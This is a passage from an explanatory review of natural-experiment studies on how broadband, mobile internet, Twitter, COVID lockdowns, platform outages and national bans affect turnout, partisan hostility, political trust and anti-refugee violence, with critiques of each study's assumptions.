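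The long period makes the Italian study more informative than a single before-and-after comparison, but it also requires a stronger assumption. The instrument is valid only if, without broadband, municipalities far from an exchange would have followed the same political path as nearer ones for more than a decade, through the collapse of a government and a severe recession. If Five Star would have appealed to well-connected towns anyway, for instance because they had more young graduates without steady jobs, the same reversal would have appeared without broadband.

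In the northern Italian province of Trentino, the provincial government rolled out faster broadband in stages. Poy and Schüller used this staging to study elections in the social media era and found that faster broadband increased turnout in national elections. It also shifted several parties' vote shares significantly, though probably only temporarily. Placebo tests supported a causal reading, and households did take up the faster connections. One small province can't establish much about Italy or Europe. But if the study had stopped after the first election, readers could easily have mistaken the change in party support for a lasting change in what voters wanted.

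### Partisan hostility in the United States

American researchers have focused more on how much the two sides dislike each other than on who wins. Affective polarization is the gap between a person's warmth toward their own party and toward the opposing one. *The Hostile Audience* (Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar, 2015) uses differences in right-of-way laws between states to test whether broadband widens this gap. These laws determine what a city can charge or demand of a company that wants to lay cable under its streets and parks. Where the laws are permissive, building is cheaper and more companies offer broadband.

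Lelkes and colleagues scored each state on 52 features of its laws, all of which predate 2002, and counted the broadband providers in each county. They measured hostility among 114,803 partisans in large telephone surveys from the 2004 and 2008 presidential campaigns, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which 0.5 means rating both candidates equally. If every state had adopted the most permissive laws, average hostility would have risen from 0.65 to about 0.67. On the survey's original ratings out of ten, the average partisan's preference for their own candidate over the opponent would have grown from 3 points to 3.4. Hostility rose by about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale between the county with the fewest providers and the county with the most, which is half the difference associated with political interest.

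Lelkes and colleagues think broadband worked by adding time online without much changing the mix of what people read. Someone who reads twice as much news that favors their side as balanced news, and then doubles their reading of both, also doubles the gap between the two. In browsing data from 2004, people with broadband visited about twice as much partisan news as people with dial-up. In a 2012 survey, 19% of Democrats with broadband regularly used liberal sites, against 3% of those with dial-up. These figures compare people who chose different connections and don't use the instrument, so the differences may not be due to broadband itself.

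#### Could the laws have worked by another route?

The estimate holds only if right-of-way laws affected hostility solely through broadband and no other factor influenced both the laws and hostility. Politics could be such a factor, for example if conservative states deregulated more and were also becoming angrier. Lelkes and colleagues found no significant relationship between the laws and voters' ideology, the governor's party, the legislature's ideology, income or education. Hostility in 2000, before most people had broadband, also didn't predict how permissive a state's laws were. These are good checks, but they compare at most 48 states, so a moderate relationship could easily fail to reach significance.

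The laws could also have changed more than internet access. Trenches dug for broadband can also carry cable television, including Fox News and MSNBC, so a state that made digging cheaper may have given its residents more partisan television as well as more partisan websites. The index also includes tax incentives and cheap loans for broadband, and governments that offer these may court technology firms in other ways. Lelkes and colleagues got the same results from each component of the index, but the components are so closely correlated that this does little to rule out these other explanations.

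The study's best answer to concerns about political motives behind the laws is a second kind of instrument, terrain. Steep or rough ground makes cable more expensive to lay, and legislatures don't control terrain. The two estimates based on terrain were 0.015 to 0.02, against 0.032 for the laws, and all three were positive and statistically significant. A hidden political motive behind the laws can't explain why people in hilly counties were less hostile. But mountains also affect where people live, what work they do and what television they receive. The cable television objection applies to both instruments, because hills make cable television more expensive to provide too.

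The laws may also be too weak an instrument. The F-statistic, which measures how well the laws predict access, was about 8.4, and researchers usually want at least 10. As a result, even a small effect of the laws through something other than access could account for much of the estimate.

*Was Obama Elected by the Internet?* used the same right-of-way laws to compare counties on either side of state borders, where people are more alike than in two whole states. It linked internet penetration to higher turnout, more donations to the Democrats and a higher Democratic vote in 2008. If the laws changed votes through broadband, that doesn't violate the assumption. But it affects how to interpret the hostility scale, because Lelkes and colleagues used feelings about candidates as a stand-in for feelings about parties. If broadband exposed Democrats to more of Barack Obama's campaign, they could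 have grown fonder of Obama and scored as more hostile without disliking Republicans any more than before. In a review of the hostility study, the Polarization Research Lab also suggests comparing places before and after broadband arrived, though it acknowledges that the surveys may not go back far enough.

#### Mobile internet and Twitter

*Mobile Internet and Political Polarization* (Melnikov, 2021) studies the spread of 3G in the United States, using Gallup interviews with about 1.8 million people between 2008 and 2017. After 3G reached their area, Democrats became more liberal and Republicans more conservative. But heavy users of the internet and social media moved toward the Democrats whichever party they belonged to, while light users moved toward the Republicans, which doesn't fit the familiar account of each party retreating into its own part of the internet. An average over the whole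 population would have missed most of this, because the two movements partly cancel out. The split by use is also the weakest part of the study, since people choose how much to use social media, and the views of heavy and light users may already have been diverging before 3G arrived.

Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, isolated the effect of a single platform, Twitter. It first became popular in March 2007 at South by Southwest, a technology, film and music festival in Texas. People who joined there drew in friends at home, and because a social network is more useful when one's friends are on it, their counties still had more users years later. The instrument is the number of the festival's Twitter followers in a county who joined Twitter that month. They controlled for the number who had joined earlier, so they were comparing counties with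 a similar interest in the festival that differed by chance in when those followers joined.

Fujiwara and colleagues found that a 10% increase in a county's Twitter users lowered Donald Trump's vote share by about 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. They found little effect on earlier presidential elections or on elections to Congress. Twitter's users leaned liberal, as did its posts, especially those about Trump, and the shift seems to have come from moderates. The study is evidence against the idea that social media must favour populists.

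The lack of an effect in other races suggests that festival counties weren't simply turning Democratic, since their votes for Congress should then have moved as well. But Trump put off many educated voters who still backed other Republicans, and a county that sends people to a technology festival probably has more of these voters. Fujiwara and colleagues control for education and many other characteristics, but checks on elections before 2016 can't rule out a reaction that began when Trump became the candidate.

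### Polarization across countries

Partisan hostility has fallen in some countries as people went online, which is evidence against the internet being a powerful cause of it everywhere. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2020) uses about four decades of surveys from a group of rich democracies. Hostility grew most in the United States, where the average American rated their own party 27 points above the other on a 100-point scale in 1978 and 46 points above it in 2016. The gap shrank in several other countries, including Germany and Sweden, although their citizens took up the internet just as eagerly.

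This comparison is not a natural experiment, because nobody knows what would have happened in Sweden without the internet. Polarization there might have fallen faster. With only a dozen countries, we also can't separate the internet's effect from that of everything else that changed over forty years. The trends do rule out the simple account that the internet greatly raises hostility in every country, and they are consistent with the modest broadband effect. Lelkes and colleagues estimate that the growth in providers between 2000 and 2008 added only about 0.03 to hostility on their scale. They note that American hostility began rising at least two decades before most people had the internet, and they consider broadband an aggravating factor that may not be the main cause.

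The cross-country trends are therefore compatible with the American estimates. More time online may increase hostility in a country with two parties and openly partisan news, but do little where several parties have to form coalitions and most people still watch a public broadcaster. The trends alone can't confirm that explanation, but they make it risky to apply an American estimate elsewhere.

### Why the sign changes

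The household with 15 hours online showed how the amount of politics people see can rise or fall. The slant of that politics also matters. A medium full of attacks on the government will have little effect on people whose newspapers already printed them, and a large effect on people who had only state television. The table lists what each rollout probably added and replaced.

| Rollout | What the new medium carried | What people had before, or gave up | Political effect |
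|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband in Germany, before social media | Mostly entertainment | Television with regular news | Slightly lower turnout, no party gained |
| Broadband in Italy, after 2008 | Social media and online organising | A political press with little room for outsiders | Turnout recovered, Five Star gained |
| 3G with a free internet and a controlled press | Independent and critical news | Official news | Large fall in approval |
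| 3G with a censored internet | Content the government allowed | Official news | No change in approval |
| Broadband in the United States, 2004 and 2008 | More of everything, including partisan news | Slower access to a similar mix | Slightly more hostility |
| Twitter in the United States, 2016 and 2020 | Liberal-leaning posts, many about Trump | Other news and social media | Lower vote for Trump |

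Researchers worked out most of the middle two columns after seeing the results, and explanations made that way can fit almost any effect, positive or negative. The best evidence for them comes from cases where the technology stayed the same and the content differed. For example, 3G brought people online in both censored and uncensored countries but lowered approval only in the uncensored ones. The effect in Italy also changed sign after 2008, although many other things changed there too.

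One platform can also have opposing political effects. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, whose work Guriev and colleagues cite, found that the spread of the Russian social network VK increased both protests and support for the government. A small group of opponents could use the network to organise, while the larger public saw content that favoured the authorities. Studying only protests or only opinion polls would have missed one of these effects.

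Campante and Hojman found that the arrival of broadcast television in the United States reduced polarization. Lelkes and colleagues argue that this complements their own result, because the national networks gave everyone much the same non-partisan news, while broadband gave partisans more of the news they preferred.

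## Lockdowns: more time online, and everything else at once

Phone companies took a decade to bring mobile internet to most of Europe, whereas lockdowns suddenly gave people who already had the internet more time to use it. Within two weeks in March 2020, seven Western European governments ordered their citizens to stay at home. Twitter reported 24% more daily users in the first months of the pandemic. The change was large, had an exact date and had a cause unrelated to anyone's media habits, so researchers may be tempted to use it to study how extra hours online affect politics.

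Much else changed in the same days. People fell ill or feared that they would, lost work, and watched their governments take powers they had never used in peacetime. A survey from before and after the date can only measure the total:

Change in attitudes = effect of extra media use + effect of fear and illness + effect of lost work + effect of the government's response

The last three terms could easily be larger than the first. In *Is Populism reversible?*, Bordignon, Franzoni and Gamalerio (2023) compared Italian municipalities where the lockdown stopped many people from working with those where it stopped few. The resulting economic insecurity helped progressive and left-wing parties in local elections, an effect that could occur without any change in media use.

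Even the direction of the media effect is uncertain, because people who spend more time online don't necessarily see more political content. *Understanding mental health conditions and key coping strategies utilized during major lockdowns* used Google search data from the Caribbean. Searches for "fear" and "depression" rose after the major lockdowns began, but searches for news, which had been high until then, fell.

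### Trust in governments in March 2020

*The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) used an online survey that happened to be running in 15 countries that month. Seven of them, including Italy, France and the United Kingdom, began strict national lockdowns before the survey ended. The survey company invited people in batches until it had about 1,000 respondents in each country, so in those seven countries some people answered before the lockdown began and others after. The paper uses an interrupted time series design to compare these two groups, which were similar in age, gender and education.

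After the lockdowns began, support for the party of the prime minister or president was about 4 percentage points higher. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy were each higher by about 3% of the answer scale. People's left–right positions and interest in politics didn't change.

The left–right question was the survey's closest measure of preferences, and the answers suggest that people thought more highly of their leaders without wanting different policies. But people rarely change where they place themselves on that scale within a few weeks. The result is weak evidence about slower changes, or about narrower ones such as how much liberty people would give up for safety.

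Bol and colleagues concluded that citizens saw the lockdowns as necessary and rewarded the governments responsible. Schraff (2021), in *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic*, argued that the virus, rather than the lockdown, raised trust. In a representative Dutch survey from March 2020, the apparent effect of the lockdown disappeared once the model let trust follow a curve over time rather than a straight line, but infections robustly predicted trust. As the virus spread, people's views of the economy and their trust in one another also predicted their political trust less well. Schraff thinks anxiety displaced the usual judgements and led people to cling to their institutions.

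The shape of the trend matters because governments locked down when infections were accelerating. Suppose that trust depends only on fear, and fear doubles every week. Weekly readings of trust are 50, 51, 53 and 57, and a lockdown that has no effect begins just before the fourth. A straight line fitted to the first three readings predicts a fourth of about 54.3, so a researcher who assumes a linear trend will credit the lockdown with a gain of 2.7 points, which is about the size of the effect on trust in the seven countries.

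Bol and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They controlled for a linear time trend and for the number of deaths, which was accelerating, and neither explained the rise in support. But their model assumes that a death has the same effect in every country. Far more people were dying in Italy than in Denmark, but Danes could be frightened without a death toll as high as Italy's, so the raw count is a poor measure of fear. They also found no jump in support when schools or workplaces closed, which seems to favour the lockdown as the cause. But those closures usually came before the lockdown, and a curve like the one above produces a false jump only at a late date. With the same four readings, a straight-line model would show a small fall in trust for a measure introduced a week earlier.

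Schraff's alternative has problems too. If people take days or weeks to respond, a flexible curve can absorb a real effect as well as a false one. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* found that satisfaction with the government rose at once in New Zealand, while trust in institutions seems to have built up more gradually. In data from one country over one month, it is also hard to separate the effect of infections from the effect of anything else that was growing quickly, including news coverage of infections.

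Other data partly support Schraff. Van der Meer, Steenvoorden and Ouattara (2023), in *Fear and the COVID-19 rally round the flag*, followed the same Dutch people from a few days before the first lockdown until October and found that fear of infection was part of the reason their trust rose. Hegewald and Schraff, in *Who rallies around the flag?*, found the largest gains among older people, who were in the most danger. But Zoch and Wamsler (2024), in *From rally to reality*, cite a Dutch difference-in-differences study by Oude Groeniger and colleagues that did find a substantial effect of the lockdown announcement. In Zoch and Wamsler's own panel of 21,001 Germans, local infection rates made little difference to trust. However, their first pandemic interviews took place in autumn 2020 or later, so they can't show what happened in March.

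The anxiety explanation is the weakest part of Schraff's case. Lehrer, in *Rallying around the leader in times of crises*, separated a sense of threat from anxiety, which other studies tend to lump together, and found in German panel data that threat raised approval of the leader while anxiety lowered it. Neither account explains why the effect varied so much between countries. Trust rose strongly in Austria but not in France, according to *Ethnic diversity and political trust at the onset of the COVID-19 pandemic*, although the two countries locked down a day apart.

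On balance, Schraff is right that the seven-country comparison can't show that the lockdown caused the rise in trust, but hasn't shown that infections alone caused it. The rise is well established, and in Germany it lasted for at least a year. Average trust there rose from 2.37 to 2.55 on a scale from 1 to 4 before falling in the second year, according to the University of Oldenburg's *How the COVID-19 pandemic has affected political trust*.

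Both sides of the dispute leave out time spent online. Bol and colleagues did consider whether support rose because leaders announced the lockdowns in televised speeches to very large audiences. Support was higher after the announcements, but the difference was not statistically significant. Since announcement and enforcement usually came only days apart, a survey of this size can hardly separate the effect of the speech from that of the policy.

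### Either side of a lockdown border

Comparing neighbouring towns under different rules controls for whatever the towns shared, including the national news and much of the fear of the virus. Italy made such a comparison possible on 23 February 2020, when the government sealed off ten small municipalities around Codogno in Lombardy. More than 50,000 people lived in this red zone, which police enforced with 35 checkpoints. Doctors had found the first case there partly by chance, after one of them tested a pneumonia patient on a hunch. Later research found that the virus was spreading at a similar rate in nearby towns that stayed open.

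*Breaking Down the Lockdown* (Biliotti, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues, 2022) compared 27,862 tweets from the red zone and from other towns within 50 kilometres. It used a language model to identify tweets that expressed uncertainty or negative feelings, and word lists to sort them by topic. The share of tweets expressing uncertainty about the economy fell by 1.8 percentage points in the red zone relative to the neighbouring towns, and the share expressing uncertainty about the lockdown rules fell by 4.1 points. But negative tweets about politics rose by 1.8 points relative to the neighbouring towns, and by 2.7 points after the whole country locked down in March.

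The political result is fragile. Biliotti and colleagues tested many outcomes, and after they corrected for this, the 1.8-point rise was no longer statistically significant. The 2.7-point rise remained significant, but by then both groups of towns were under lockdown, so it can only reflect how the earlier start affected people. Almost half of that rise comes from the neighbouring towns, where tweets about politics became less negative. The red-zone tweets came from just 58 accounts in eight towns, so a few angry users could have produced the whole effect. Red-zone residents also knew that people from their own towns were in intensive care, which may have frightened them more than people in towns where the virus was just as common but nobody had looked for it.

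A larger French study points the other way. In May 2020, France relaxed its lockdown faster in departments it classed as green than in those it classed as red. The first round of the municipal elections had taken place two days before the national lockdown, and the government postponed the second until 28 June. Giommoni and Loumeau (2021), in *Lockdown and Voting Behaviour*, compared municipalities near the border between the zones in both rounds. On the red side, the incumbent's vote share was 2.5 to 6 points higher and turnout 1.5 to 5 points higher, according to Economic Policy's *Lockdown and Voting Behaviour during the Pandemic*.

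The incumbents in that election were local politicians, who hadn't decided on the lockdown. Bol and colleagues' suggestion that voters rewarded the people responsible for the policy therefore doesn't fully explain the support for these incumbents. Voters may have rallied to whoever was in charge locally, which would also fit with Italians complaining on Twitter about politics in general.

Neither border study isolates an effect of media. People on the stricter side probably spent more time online, but they also saw less of their friends and colleagues, and the studies didn't measure how either change affected them.

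### New Twitter users and Black Lives Matter

To isolate the effect of media, researchers need something that changed how much people used a platform without otherwise changing their experience of the pandemic. *Late Adoption and Collective Action* (Casanueva Artís, Avetian and colleagues, 2024) combines two chance events to construct such an instrument for Twitter in the United States.

The first is the 2007 South by Southwest festival, whose lasting effect on the number of Twitter users in each county Fujiwara and colleagues also exploited. The second is the location of super-spreading events, early outbreaks that infected 130 people on average, often in nursing homes, prisons or factories. An outbreak nearby kept people at home and made them want news and company, and joining Twitter was more attractive where many locals already used it. The instrument is the number of outbreaks within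 200 kilometres of a county, not counting those inside it, multiplied by the size of its festival network:

Instrument = nearby outbreaks × festival network

Casanueva Artís and colleagues control separately for nearby outbreaks and for festival networks. If outbreaks made people angrier, or festival counties were more progressive, the controls should account for that. The estimate then relies on the extra growth in Twitter use where both were high. For instance, Union County and Salem County in New Jersey both had many outbreaks nearby, but only Union had a large festival network, so the instrument predicts more new users in Union.

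They then looked at counties that had never held a Black Lives Matter protest. On 25 May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, and a video of the killing spread across social media. A 1% increase in the number of people who had joined Twitter since January raised the chance of a protest in the three weeks after the murder by 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 5% in these counties. Raising the instrument by one standard deviation increased new users by 6.5%, which implies a rise of 2.6 points (6.5 × 0.4), or about half the average.

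Twitter's growth also increased protests against masks and social distancing, but its effects on protests by right-wing groups were small and imprecisely estimated. In survey data, Casanueva Artís and colleagues used age as a further source of variation, because older people were more likely to be late adopters of Twitter. In counties where the instrument was high, older respondents held more progressive views on race and the police relative to younger ones, but not on abortion or the environment. The researchers attribute this to a change in preferences and not just to easier coordination.

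The checks on the instrument are thorough. It doesn't predict a county's distance from Minneapolis, its poverty rate or the strictness of its state's lockdown, and new users joined after nearby outbreaks rather than before them. A harder problem is that an outbreak could also have led existing users to spend more time on Twitter, especially where there were more of them. Some of the protest that the study attributes to new users may therefore have come from existing ones. That would still be an effect of Twitter, but the effect of each new user would be smaller than it appears.

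The percentages are also based on small numbers. Casanueva Artís and colleagues could assign only 5% to 20% of users to a county, and they identified about 31 established users in the average county. A 1% increase in newcomers therefore amounts to less than one person in the data, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

### Less politics in British newspapers

In the United Kingdom, the lockdown changed what the news was about. In *News Cycles and Satisfaction With Democracy*, Hammoud-Gallego, Foa and Romero-Vidal (2025) collected 1.5 million tweets from national newspapers and sorted them by topic and tone. They then matched the tweets to 201,144 answers to a survey that asked people which newspaper they read and whether they were satisfied with British democracy.

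In March 2020, newspapers ran fewer stories on divisive political subjects and more on entertainment, sport and home life. People paid less attention to politics, and more of them were satisfied with democracy. Satisfaction rose most among readers of papers that usually opposed the Conservative government, which narrowed the gap between the two sides. If the news caused this, extra time with the media made people more satisfied with democracy by showing them less politics, the opposite of what most people feared from a spring spent online.

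Hammoud-Gallego and colleagues say they can't establish causation. Some of their models compare readers of different newspapers in the same week, which controls for anything that affected the whole country equally. But the lockdown didn't affect Labour and Conservative voters equally. A Conservative government had begun paying the wages of millions of private-sector workers, and Labour voters might have warmed to that whatever their newspaper printed. The data also don't show which stories each person read.

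*How do media contribute to the dissemination of conspiracy beliefs?* (2026) comes closer on that last point, because it uses records of what people in Germany and German-speaking Switzerland looked at online as the pandemic began. Alternative media that endorsed conspiracy theories about the virus made people more likely to believe them, and mainstream media that debunked the theories made people less likely to. However, people with populist views or little trust in politics sought out the alternative sites and avoided the mainstream ones, so exposure wasn't random, even though web tracking measured it better.

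### Extremist searches without a surge in terrorism

In 2020, British officials and many terrorism researchers warned that bored and lonely people would radicalize themselves online. Early figures looked alarming. Searches for far-right material rose in the United States and Canada after lockdowns began. Facebook groups for the "boogaloo" movement, whose followers expect a second American civil war, reached 72,000 members, and more than half had joined within 30 days. *Mobilising Extremism in Times of Change* repeats a report that one white supremacist network in the United States gained 800% more users. In Ireland, far-right channels on the messaging app Telegram carried just over 800 messages in 2019 and 60,377 in 2020, according to research cited in *Covid-19 Protesters and the Far Right on Telegram*.

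These figures measure activity, which doesn't show how many people changed their views. The Irish total comes from a few channels in 2019 and from 34 in 2020, when the far right was moving to Telegram from elsewhere. Just Security's *COVID-19 and Terrorism in the West* points out that a jump in searches can come from a handful of people searching intensely, and that the same person often joins several groups. It cites a study of extremist forums which found that posting rose sharply on some of them but membership didn't grow significantly on any.

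Just Security also found no surge in terrorism. Jihadists carried out 21 attacks in Western countries in 2020, compared with 7 in 2019, but 2019 was unusually quiet and the yearly average since 2014 was 18. The pandemic appeared to have triggered only one of those attacks and one foiled plot. Seven right-wing cases, all in the United States, had some link to the pandemic. The clearest was a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan over her lockdown rules, and at least two of its leaders had been extremists long before.

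Terrorism is too rare to be a good measure of how many people changed their views. If attacks occur independently at an average of 18 a year, chance alone typically moves the count by about 4 in either direction (the square root of 18), so the pandemic could have raised the underlying rate by a fifth without anyone being able to tell. Lockdowns also emptied the streets and kept potential recruits from meeting in person, so attacks could have stayed level while more people came to sympathize with them. The figures are still good evidence against a great wave of violence. To test for radicalization, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after the lockdown, including some who spent little extra time online.

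### What a lockdown can identify

A study that relies on the timing of a lockdown can at best identify the combined short-run effect of the rules, the fear, the lost work and the extra screen time. A government deciding whether to impose a lockdown might want that estimate. To isolate the effect of media, researchers need to compare people who lived through the same lockdown but whose media use changed by different amounts, for reasons fixed before it began.

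The Twitter study found such a reason in the festival, and broadband speed is another candidate. Two towns under the same lockdown rules might differ only in whether their internet was fast enough for video, and a researcher could compare how their politics changed. But fast internet also let people keep their jobs by working from home, so residents of the better-connected town might have been happier with the government for reasons unrelated to what they watched.

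Comparisons of this kind can measure only differences between places. If the extra hours online raised the chance of a protest by 2 percentage points in poorly connected towns and by 5 in well-connected ones, a comparison gives 3, and the effect on the whole country can't be calculated from that figure. The extra hours also came when people were frightened, cafés were shut and few friends were around to argue with. In an ordinary spring, the same hours might have changed people's politics more, less or in another direction.

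## Platform outages and national bans

When a social network breaks down, its users lose access but little else in their lives changes. Lockdowns, by contrast, gave people more time online but also brought fear, lost work and new rules. On 4 October 2021, a faulty command during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp from the internet for about six hours. National bans last longer, but governments usually impose them during political conflicts.

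### Current exposure and accumulated effects

A sudden loss of access measures the effect of current exposure to a platform and mostly misses accumulated effects, such as opinions formed over years of use. Suppose that ten years on a social network have made Ana 12 points colder toward the governing party on a 100-point scale. Two of those points are irritation at whatever she read that day, which disappears overnight. The other 10 are settled opinions, which would take five years to fade by half if she left the network. After t days without access, her warmth would have recovered by:

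Recovery = 2 + 10 × (1 − 0.5^(t / 1,825)) points

The measured effect would be 2.0 points after one day and 2.1 points after 39 days, the length of Brazil's 2024 ban of X (formerly Twitter). A researcher who treated either figure as the network's whole effect would miss more than four-fifths of it. If Ana's settled opinions faded by half every month instead, the measured effect after 39 days would be 7.9 points. Since nobody knows in advance how fast opinions fade, a small measured effect can mean either that the platform changed opinions little or that the changes are lasting.

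Outages are therefore better suited to studying behaviour that can change within days, such as violence, than to studying settled opinions.

### Anti-refugee posts and attacks in Germany

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, used outages to test whether Facebook helped turn hostility toward refugees into violence. Two German non-profit groups had recorded 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017. Most were cases of damage to refugee homes (2,226), and the rest included 534 assaults, 225 arson attacks and 339 incidents at demonstrations. Müller and Schwarz assigned each incident to a week and to one of 4,466 municipalities.

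They measured hostility online by counting the posts that mentioned refugees each week on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). Anyone could post on the page, and the AfD, unlike other parties, set no rules against hateful comments. To measure how exposed each municipality was, they counted the residents who had been active on the page. They could locate about 3 per 10,000 inhabitants in the average municipality. Leaving out some control variables, their model is:

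Attacks per asylum seeker = β × (local page users × national refugee posts) + the municipality's usual level + the week's national level

As in other difference-in-differences designs, constant local hostility and nationwide shocks cancel out, so β is positive only if attacks rise more in municipalities with many page users when the page has more posts about refugees. Müller and Schwarz found a positive β. Between weeks with few posts (one standard deviation below the mean) and weeks with many (one above), attacks increased more in municipalities with one standard deviation more page users, by 35% of the average attack rate.

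Facebook may still not be the cause of this pattern, because municipalities with many AfD page users may also have more people who turn violent whenever refugees are in the news. The AfD's local vote share didn't predict extra attacks once the model included page users. That is some evidence against this explanation, but vote share is a poor measure of how many people might turn violent, since most AfD voters would not. Attacks could also have caused the posts.

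Outages can test both explanations. If Facebook spreads the hostility, the link between posts and attacks should weaken when people can't log on. If attacks merely provoke posts, an outage should reduce the posts and leave the attacks unchanged. Müller and Schwarz used user reports to identify 313 cases in which a municipality had severe internet problems in a given week. They also used eight weeks in which Facebook failed across Germany.

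| | Local internet outages (313) | National Facebook outages (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, relative to the average | 70% lower | 40% lower |
| β in ordinary weeks | 0.369 | 0.398 |
| Change in β during an outage | −2.037 | −0.327 |
| 95% range for that change | −3.65 to −0.42 | −0.69 to +0.04 |
| Randomly chosen false outages that gave a weaker result | 97% | 95% |

During the Facebook outages, β fell by about four-fifths, roughly as expected if Facebook was the channel. With more control variables, the fall was slightly larger and became significant at the 5% level.

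The internet result is harder to believe. Switching off a link of 0.369 should change β by about −0.369, but the estimate is more than five times that size. Müller and Schwarz suggest that an internet outage cuts people off from social media completely, while the ordinary comparison is between places with more and less use. A simpler explanation is that there were very few attacks. The average municipality had 0.0067 attacks a week, so 313 municipality-weeks at that rate would contain about two. A looser definition of an outage gave similar results with over 1,200 cases, but at the same rate those would contain only about eight attacks.

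The 40% fall during Facebook outages is also suspiciously large. Van Sambeek (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Social Media Usage on Polarization*, points out that no widespread social media outage had lasted more than a day. If attacks are spread evenly over the week, an outage that prevented every attack for a full day would lower the weekly total by 14%. To reach 40%, it would have to keep preventing every attack for almost two days after Facebook came back. The figure also comes from a simple comparison of eight weeks with all the others, so those weeks may have had fewer attacks for other reasons.

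An earlier draft drew wide attention in 2018, when the New York Times reported that attacks rose by about 50% where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018) noted that the latest draft had cut that figure to 35%, and collected other objections. The statistician Dean Eckles complained that every robustness check supported the thesis, whereas good checks push an analysis until it fails. The 2019 draft does include tests that the thesis could have failed. For example, posts on the AfD page about Islam, Jews or the European Union didn't predict attacks on refugees. The link also weakened in weeks when the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's election or the European football championship dominated the news.

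Techdirt also mocked Müller and Schwarz for using fans of Nutella, the chocolate spread, as a second measure of local Facebook use. This objection is weaker, because people who comment on a Nutella page are unlikely to be there for politics. The measure therefore helps separate Facebook use from support for the far right, and it gave similar results.

The study provides reasonable evidence that Facebook increased attacks, but poor evidence of how much. It measures violence, so it doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. A man who has hated refugees for years may see a page full of angry posts and conclude that his neighbours would approve of an attack, or he may find accomplices there. Facebook would then have changed his beliefs or his opportunities, but not what he wanted. The speed of the effect supports this reading, because hatred built up over months on Facebook would be unlikely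 to disappear in the week of an outage. In the published version, Müller and Schwarz (2021) call social media a "propagation mechanism" for violence, and they don't claim that it creates such crimes out of nothing.

### Where people go instead

The effect of an outage depends partly on what people do instead. If Ana replaces angry arguments on Facebook with equally angry ones on Twitter, her politics may not change, even if both platforms affect her strongly.

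Meta's services (Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp) went down for six hours in 2021. To see how people spent the time instead, Valet (2026), in *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, worked with Dominik Rehse to compare people's app and website use during the outage with their usual use at that time of day and week. Their data came from the devices of 11,864 people in the United States and 2,420 in Spain, which logged every app and website they opened.

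| Change for every 100 minutes lost on Meta's services | United States | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Other social media | +7 minutes | +11 minutes |
| Other messaging services | +6 minutes | +12 minutes |
| News | No clear change | +1 minute |
| All time on the device | −132 minutes | −37 minutes |

During the outage, Americans' total device time fell by more than the time they lost on Meta's services. Valet suggests that notifications from Facebook and Instagram bring people to their phones, where they then open other apps. In Spain, nearly two-thirds of the time lost on Meta's services went to other apps and websites. A study of the outage's political effects would therefore mostly have measured the effects of less screen time in the United States and of switching apps in Spain, not of a return to newspapers in either country.

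During the six-hour outage, most of the switching came from people who already used the alternatives, and people who had never used another social network hardly tried one. But everyone lost access together, so those who switched could find their friends on other networks, unlike participants in experiments that pay individuals to leave Facebook.

Some of the change seems to have lasted. Over the next four weeks, Meta's share of device time fell by 2.6 percentage points more among heavy users than among light users in the United States, and by 2.9 points more in Spain. The gap grew every week. However, Valet defined heavy users by how much they had used Meta in the four weeks before the outage. Some of them will have had an unusually heavy month, and their use would have fallen back toward normal anyway. This regression to the mean also tends to grow over time, so the outage may explain only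 part of the decline.

Substitution also makes it harder to interpret Van Sambeek's own study of outages, which found no significant effect on polarization. Van Sambeek tested whether Twitter conversations became more or less hostile on days when Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok or Snapchat failed. The conversations came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2018 and 2022. A language model, trained on about 1,000 examples that Van Sambeek had labelled by hand, classified each pair of tweet and reply as hostile, neutral or friendly.

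So many people turned to Twitter during the Meta outage that its servers struggled. The tone of Twitter can change on such a day because different people are tweeting, even if nobody has become more or less hostile. Only about 2% of tweets carried the location data needed by Van Sambeek, who acknowledges that the outages were short and the classifier imprecise. This small study can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and it offers little evidence about hostility that took years to build up.

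### Brazil's ban of X

Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X on 30 August 2024. Supporters of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro, had stormed the court, Congress and the presidential palace in January 2023, and judges had since ordered platforms to remove accounts that spread misinformation. X refused to comply, and then refused to appoint a legal representative in Brazil. The ban affected about 40 million users and ended on 8 October, after the company met the court's demands.

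Ventura, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans*, studied who stayed on the platform. They started with 14 million Portuguese-language tweets containing links, posted in the 90 days before the ban, and picked out 9,061 people who had shared links to at least five different political news sites. They collected the full timelines of 7,471 of them from June to December 2024. These are unusually political users, but a small group like this produces most of the political content on the platform.

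They estimated ideology with correspondence analysis, which places users and news sites along a line so that people who share the same sites end up close together. The method doesn't require anyone to label sites as left or right first. The resulting scores correlated at 0.85 with survey-based measures.

Right-leaning users were much more likely to evade the ban, typically with virtual private networks. The ratio of right-leaning to left-leaning posting rose to 5.8 times its June level. Right-leaning users may still have posted less than before. For example, the ratio would rise by that much if they kept up 58% of their usual posting and left-leaning users only 10%.

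Ventura and colleagues think that users had two reasons to follow their own side. First, obeying the ban showed respect for the court, while getting around it showed loyalty to the opposition. Second, once most left-leaning users had gone, those who remained found less worth reading. The second reason still applied after the court lifted the ban, because left-leaning users who returned found fewer allies than before. Ventura and colleagues call this a ratchet effect. By the end of December, 9% of the politically engaged users had not come back. Some Brazilians had joined the rival network Bluesky, where *A Blue Start* (2025) recorded a spike in new accounts when the ban began.

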